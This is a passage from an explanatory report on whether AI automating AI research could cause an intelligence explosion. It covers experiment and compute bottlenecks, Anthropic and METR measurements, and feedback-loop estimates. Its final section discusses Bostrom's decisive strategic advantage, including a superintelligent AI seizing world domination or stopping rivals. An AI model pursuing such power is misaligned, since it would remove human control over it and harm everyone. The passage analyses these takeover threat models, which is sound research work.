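The first model able to replace human AI researchers could therefore start work as a very large number of copies, even without idle chips. A long pause in training larger models would make the jump larger if chip production continued, because more hardware would be ready when training resumed. A sudden improvement in algorithms would have a similar effect, since every existing chip would do more.

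## Experiments, data and other inputs that thinking cannot replace

A huge number of machine researchers would have many ideas, but they would still have to find out which ones worked. Kevin Kelly, who had already criticised Kurzweil's charts, raised this objection in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

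### Experiments that take time

"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Biologists have to run experiments, and they can't hurry a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run fast, but somebody has to check them against real cells, which are slow. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but he denied that the big discoveries would follow within hours or days.

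*Think Twice* (2013), a reply on another blog, starts with inventions that people had the means to make long before they did. The Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago but took more than two thousand years to build a microscope. So a cleverer mind might get more out of existing knowledge, though nobody knows how many such discoveries are left.

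The reply also lists ways to speed up experiments: doing each one faster, using less material, running many at once and choosing better ones. Suppose a question takes 1,000 week-long experiments to answer. Done one after another, they would take 19 years. If a researcher could pick out the ten that matter, those would take ten weeks. Running all 1,000 at once would take one week. Robots in drug research already run experiments in parallel, with one machine testing 1,536 compounds at once using 23 nanolitres of each.

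Choosing experiments better and using more robots don't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, whether it has a hundred patients or a hundred thousand. Doctors can sometimes measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour, but they first need evidence that it predicts survival.

Simulation works well when people know the rules that govern a system, as they do for bridges. It works much less well for a whole cell, because biologists don't yet know all the rules. *Think Twice* accepts that real experiments will have to confirm the models, so it disagrees with Kelly mostly about how many experiments are needed and how slow they must be. It also suggests that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds, a claim that goes far beyond what its examples support.

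AI research is an easier case than biology because its experiments run on computers. They still take time, but they mainly use compute.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose research needs both thinking and experiments. If every idea needs one experiment, progress equals the number of ideas or the number of experiments, whichever is smaller. When experiments are the scarcer input, having a thousand times as many ideas adds nothing without more experiments. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If careful thought can replace an experiment, the two are substitutes.

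Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists often describe them with this formula:

F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is useful research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers use σ% more thinking per experiment. The table shows what happens when thinking increases and experiments don't.

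| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

Below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one sets a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

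*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this idea to the whole economy. It treated output as a combination of many tasks with σ below 1, so that the weakest links limit the total. When machines take over a task, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed it in 1967.

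Suppose that σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. With a fixed workforce and no other new technology, output in this model eventually grows by about 2% a year. After 230 years machines do 90% of the tasks, and growth is still about 2%. The three economists conclude that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, but only if people keep some essential tasks. If machines took over the last one, human labour would no longer limit growth, which would then depend on how fast the economy could build machines.

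### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ means for an AI company whose software does its own research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, growth runs away when λ is larger than β, the same condition as before. If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if β is negative, in which case a fixed team of people would be enough for runaway growth. They find that fairly implausible.

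When σ is 1, λ is multiplied by the share that thinking contributes to research. Forethought put this share at 0.7 for research in general, because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this lowers the growth exponent p from 1.1 to 0.92, so growth slows instead of running away. The share may be smaller in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which would lower p to 0.7.

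To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed with the ratio of computing prices to researchers' wages. Their 27 observations gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Leading models keep getting bigger, so useful experiments may have to get bigger as well. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

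The two versions disagree because, relative to researchers, compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies used far more compute, which looks like switching to the cheaper input. But models grew so fast that the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose anyway. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with people, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

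Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. One method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

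The first result implies that extra AI researchers could make up for compute that stopped growing, while the second implies that they would add almost nothing. In the second case, progress would continue only as fast as the existing experiments allowed, and would slow as ideas got harder to find.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on whether methods work equally well in small and large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two in a small training run and by a factor of a thousand in a run ten billion times larger. Testing the algorithm at only one size would not reveal that its benefit grows with scale.

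Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few algorithms of this kind may explain most past progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives a higher figure, 21.7, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, the total at small scale stayed below 100.

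The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The table extrapolates these trends to the amount of compute that developers used for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times |
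| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any size | 2.6 times |
| All three together | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and, measured logarithmically, make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

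If this is right, algorithmic efficiency can appear to rise without anyone discovering anything. A company that trained the same kind of transformer with more compute every year would appear to improve its efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, these gains would stop, and only new discoveries could raise efficiency. That would support Epoch AI's suspicion that past software progress depended on better hardware, which would make estimates of r too optimistic for a fixed number of chips.

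Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make such algorithms harder to discover. Their own experiments partly contradict this, because they found the transformer's growing advantage by testing tiny models of several sizes. But extrapolating from small models can go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the scaling laws described in the last section, recommended too little data for large models, partly because the models they studied were small. Correcting that mistake produced the 3.7-fold gain in the table.

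### Data

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement in AI that extra compute doesn't explain. This includes better training data, so Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of this progress. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He credits training data that developers wrote or selected to teach the skills that people test. He calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the claim by training both old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

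*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like this. The experimenters combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and gave the resulting models ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small, and small models probably benefit most from carefully chosen data. Newer designs also stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, put the gain from better datasets at no more than about threefold.

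Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same web pages, and filtering a fixed collection can improve it only to a limited extent. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge took the need for so much expert-written material as a sign that today's models lack a general intelligence's ability to learn, and he lengthened his forecasts slightly.

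Machine researchers could do some of this work themselves. They could filter a dataset, train a small model on it and see whether the model improved. In mathematics and programming, they can also produce new examples and check the answers automatically. This is much harder in fields where it takes an expert or a long wait to find out whether an answer was right.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that running out of human data would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. In the growth equation, this is a lower k with the same p. The argument fails if the shortage gets worse as AI improves, because that would lower p. Forethought describes one way this could happen. Today's models know a great deal about transformers because people have written so much about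 them, but there will be no textbooks on methods that AI has just invented.

### Picking the easy improvements

AI may also run short of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI researcher to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the AI's reach, M the money spent on machines and H the money spent on people. The share of improvements still to be found is:

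he^(−aM − bH) + (1 − h)e^(−bH)

Suppose that people working alone find half of the remaining improvements with every million dollars they spend, and that AI works ten times as fast on the same budget but can reach only 60% of all the improvements. With $100,000, AI finds 30% of the improvements and people find 7%. With a million dollars, AI finds 60% and people find 50%. With two million, AI still finds 60% and people find 75%.

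The best plan is to use AI first and then switch to people. Each new AI model brings a burst of progress, and then the old pace returns until a better model arrives. AI can keep the process going alone only if there are enough undiscovered improvements just above its current reach. Each round of discoveries then extends the next model's reach by more than the previous round did.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days working on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by 11%. Karpathy confirmed that he had missed these changes but didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two changes contributed by AI saved about 1% each, while a new training method invented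 by people saved 21%.

AI can now solve much harder problems than it could then. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted in October 2026, was not an easy problem. This fits the model, in which later machines solve harder problems, but it makes the early examples a poor guide to the current limit.

### From code to finished software

The best measurements of a human bottleneck come from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, ending with agents that work unsupervised.

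| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | more than 16-fold |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. In the earlier table, that value limits the total gain to 26%, however much AI produces. This is close to 30% partly by luck, since their model has several stages and different weights.

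The study also covered four app marketplaces. More new apps were being released, but people didn't use new apps any more than before. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The study couldn't measure quality directly, and it left out software that companies write for their own use. The result is still good evidence that a large speed-up in one task can have a small effect on the final product.

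### Working around a shortage

These estimates all describe people who organised their work around the prices of the time. From 2014 to 2024, compute was getting cheaper and good researchers were expensive, so AI companies had good reason to develop methods that used a lot of compute and little of researchers' time. They also preferred algorithms that worked well at large scale, since they expected to have more compute every year. If thinking became almost free while the number of chips stayed fixed, researchers, human or machine, would look for different methods. They could plan each experiment for much longer, stop failing runs early and search for algorithms that work well in small models.

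The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that inputs are usually harder to replace in the short run than after people have had time to reorganise. For example, a programming team that still reads every line of AI-written code is limited by how fast it can review, but it could build automatic tests or give the review to another AI.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the effect of such a change depends on how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If they can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time improvement speeds up research but doesn't change the condition for a runaway. If machine researchers kept getting better at shrinking experiments, the number of useful experiments would keep growing on a fixed set of chips. In TasteVal, a test from October 2026, an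 AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, which is some evidence that machine researchers can use experiments well.

Redesigning experiments can't remove every shortage. An experiment can shrink only so far before it stops being informative about large models, and a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well thinking can replace compute. These would provide much better evidence than data on past spending by four companies.

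## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The best-known randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers found that AI slowed them down. Joel Becker and three colleagues ran it for METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

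AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. But the developers also overestimated their speed with AI by about half, and that mistake still matters because many newer figures are people's own estimates.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain was probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 put their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

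### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed figures about AI research come from inside Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures only the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

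In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much AI increased their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure was about 2.7 times.

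In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and another graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work under high-level human instruction and supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measure.

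Part of the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. If Claude already does most of a task and starts doing slightly more, the whole task can move into the "led by AI" category. The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

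In October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

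### Choosing what to try

Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide what to build and test. Favaro and Clark looked for evidence of whether models can make such decisions in records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed various models only the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

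Favaro and Clark deliberately chose moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. A system that made average choices might do well on this test. The improvement between models is better evidence, since every model faced the same 129 decisions.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

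AI does better when people set the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But a computer can check this kind of work quickly, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI chooses problems to study.

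Favaro and Clark argue that choosing good problems may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could spend most of her time choosing them and direct far more work than before. That would help only if there were enough compute for the extra experiments.

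### Why faster coding is not the same as faster progress

Time saved, code written and research progress are three different quantities. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half planning experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole job takes 56% as long as before, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. She may also write much more code than before, because it takes less time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one group of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do four years of that work, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

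Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by a smaller factor. If researchers account for a third of the cost of research and compute for the rest, and the two are moderately easy to substitute, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Some of that extra effort duplicates other work, so with λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. Code output could therefore rise eightfold and personal output fourfold while AI progress speeds up only modestly. Demirer and colleagues similarly found a smaller increase in finished software than in code.

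Progress on some measures has sped up. Favaro and Clark point out that the length of task a model can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But companies were also spending much more on compute, and Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The faster trend alone doesn't show that AI caused the speedup.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

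Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the software feedback loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In this version of their model, its strength is the product of three numbers:

strength = returns to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency

As before, the threshold is 1. The "points" belong to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

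For returns to research, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both triple every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For the last number, they found that multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points, and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

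This is because ideas get harder to find. With these figures, gaining one more point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, and keeping efficiency growing at the same percentage rate then takes roughly 15% more research effort. If the extra point increases AI's contribution to research by more than that, progress speeds up.

One estimate of how much each point has raised research productivity comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. That would put the strength of the loop at about 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, research would have had to become almost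 12 times as productive.

The fourfold figure is also on the high side, because it describes what people produce rather than all research effort. If researchers make up a third of the cost, each point was worth only about 3%, and the loop's strength was about 0.19.

Other assumptions could raise the result. The table uses four estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites and keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year.

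| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per point | Strength if research became 4 times as productive | Strength if it became twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI and covers every stage of training, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. With tenfold progress and a fourfold gain in productivity, the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If such work made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year.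 With threefold progress, each point would then have to be worth 21%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the last eight of the 16 points brought the whole fourfold gain, each was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

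Anthropic's index, published a few days after their paper appeared in mid-September, suggests that AI has become more useful for research. But it can't replace the 9% figure, because it doesn't measure how much total research productivity rises with each point on the index. On current evidence, the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026 but was getting stronger, and it's too uncertain to say when it might become self-sustaining.

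### A sceptic and a warning

Two essays from late September drew very different conclusions from much the same evidence. In one, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His earlier doubts rested on how hard minds are to design. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

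Naam estimates that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength. By the calculation above, research would then become only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. A fourfold gain for researchers would have about the same effect if they make up a third of the cost of research. So Naam's estimate is reasonable if compute limits research about as much as its share of the cost suggests, but too low if AI can also make experiments much more efficient.

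A day later, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark of Anthropic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could run enough copies of an expert-level AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions more.

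*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They asked governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and to prepare ways of slowing an intelligence explosion. They also said that such an explosion was far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they mentioned: limited compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

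The names on the paper show that people with inside knowledge take the possibility seriously. They add less to the evidence, because some of the paper's main figures, including the rise to 26%, are Anthropic's own. The warning conflicts with Naam's argument less than it seems to. He argues mainly from the strength of the loop measured so far, with humans still doing much of the work. The warning is about what happens after AI takes over the rest, when the supply of researchers could jump a thousandfold. A weak loop today is evidence about that future only if what limits research now, such as compute for experiments, would still limit it then.

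In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith explained why he had come to doubt that people are arguing about the right thing. When he introduced Naam's essay on his blog, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happened first. Steady growth at the present rate could lead to superintelligence, so a loop strength below 1 is not a reason to expect AI to stay near the human level.

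### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on when AI will be able to do all of the research and how much faster progress will be after that. On the first question, Favaro and Clark wrote in June that if the trend in task length held, by the end of 2026 AI might manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. According to GovAI, OpenAI was reporting by September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. On the second question, forecasters are as uncertain about returns and bottlenecks as everyone else.

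Past forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. That record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will soon stop improving. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because AI can also beat expectations when companies spend more on chips. METR asked about acceleration directly in August 2025. Experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, but it is too early to score these forecasts.

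### Has the singularity begun?

Some prominent people say that the singularity has already started, but they mean different things by it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". "Event horizon" comes from Vinge's school, which holds that nobody can predict what will happen after superhuman minds arrive. Yet Altman then predicted what AI and robots would do in each of the next few years. He described technological progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks steep ahead and flat behind, which is Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change. He called the use of AI to help AI researchers a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, so he wasn't claiming that AI was already improving itself without human researchers.

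Elon Musk used the word even more loosely in January 2026, when he posted "We have entered the Singularity" in reply to the founder of the image company Midjourney. The founder had finished more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. That is a good example of AI saving a programmer's time, but it doesn't show whether each generation of AI is speeding up the next.

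Clark's claim, the closest to Good's idea, is a forecast. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that stage, and Favaro and Clark wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Even such a system would meet only the second of the five conditions for a singularity, because its successors might still improve more and more slowly.

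Anthropic has also said that discoveries that make better use of compute are multipliers that "stack", in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in November. Stacking multipliers is ordinary compounding unless each one takes less time to find than the one before. Anthropic expects that to happen as Claude learns to find them by itself.

If the singularity means a period in which technology changes human affairs beyond prediction or control, the measurements don't show that it has begun. AI is clearly helping people build better AI, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But in mid-2026 the feedback loop in software was probably still too weak to accelerate without more people and chips.

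## Whether greater intelligence brings decisive power

If the loop did run away, one company might have a system far more intelligent than anyone else's. The last of the five claims is that this system, or the people who controlled it, could then dominate the world. Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

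### Bostrom's argument

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are enough to let it dominate the world completely. If it uses that advantage, the result may be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. That body could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

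A decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler might have to withstand every attack that others could make, now or later.

Decisive power therefore depends on the gap between the leading project and its closest rival, which depends on how fast ability is growing. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, the leading project would probably finish before the second had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance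 together. If it took months or years, either could happen.

An actor also has to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people dislike risk. A government would probably not attempt a takeover if it had even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI might.

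The American bombs also probably weren't enough for domination. One reader of Grace's summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Another proposed a better example, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were major reasons for the Spanish victories. Technology alone clearly didn't decide the outcome, although the small group of Spaniards still ended up in charge.

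### What a three-month lead is worth

If ability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival, provided nothing leaks and nobody copies anything.

| Ability doubles every | Value of a three-month lead | Lead needed to be 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 10 years |
| Four months | 1.7 times | more than 3 years |
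| Month | 8 times | 10 months |
| Two weeks | about 90 times | 20 weeks |

Ability in this sense is easier to define than to measure, but the pattern holds for any measure that grows exponentially. The four-month row matches the recent pace of METR's time horizon. At that pace, a three-month lead is commercially valuable but far from decisive.

Growth in the table is exponential, so the ratio between the two projects' capabilities stays the same. If the growth rate rises over time, so does the ratio. On the p = 2 curve from the start of the report, a three-month lead makes the leader only 2.5% more capable at first. When the leader reaches 1,000 times its starting capability, it is 26 times as capable as its rival, which is still three months behind. If p is below 1, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists the widening gap among the dangers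 of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

If ability has a ceiling, the rival would eventually catch up, reaching it about three months after the leader. The leader would therefore have roughly three months to secure a lasting advantage. That is too short to build a chip factory, so it would have to stop its rival directly, as Yudkowsky thought it might, or gain enough resources in that time to stay ahead.

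Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing view in a guest section of Grace's summary. He argued that a small group with better technology usually makes progress more slowly than the rest of the world put together, so the world catches up. Like Hanson, he expected the group to sell or license its technology. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

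AI companies have since become much larger. According to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in November 2026. A company of that size would need to become only about 120 times as productive to match Christiano's imaginary team. That would take seven years if ability doubled every year, and everyone else would also be improving in that time, but it would take just over three months if ability doubled every two weeks.

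Another reader objected that a project might only need to overpower the world's armed forces, not outproduce the whole world. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than those forces. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

### Copying, trade and coalitions

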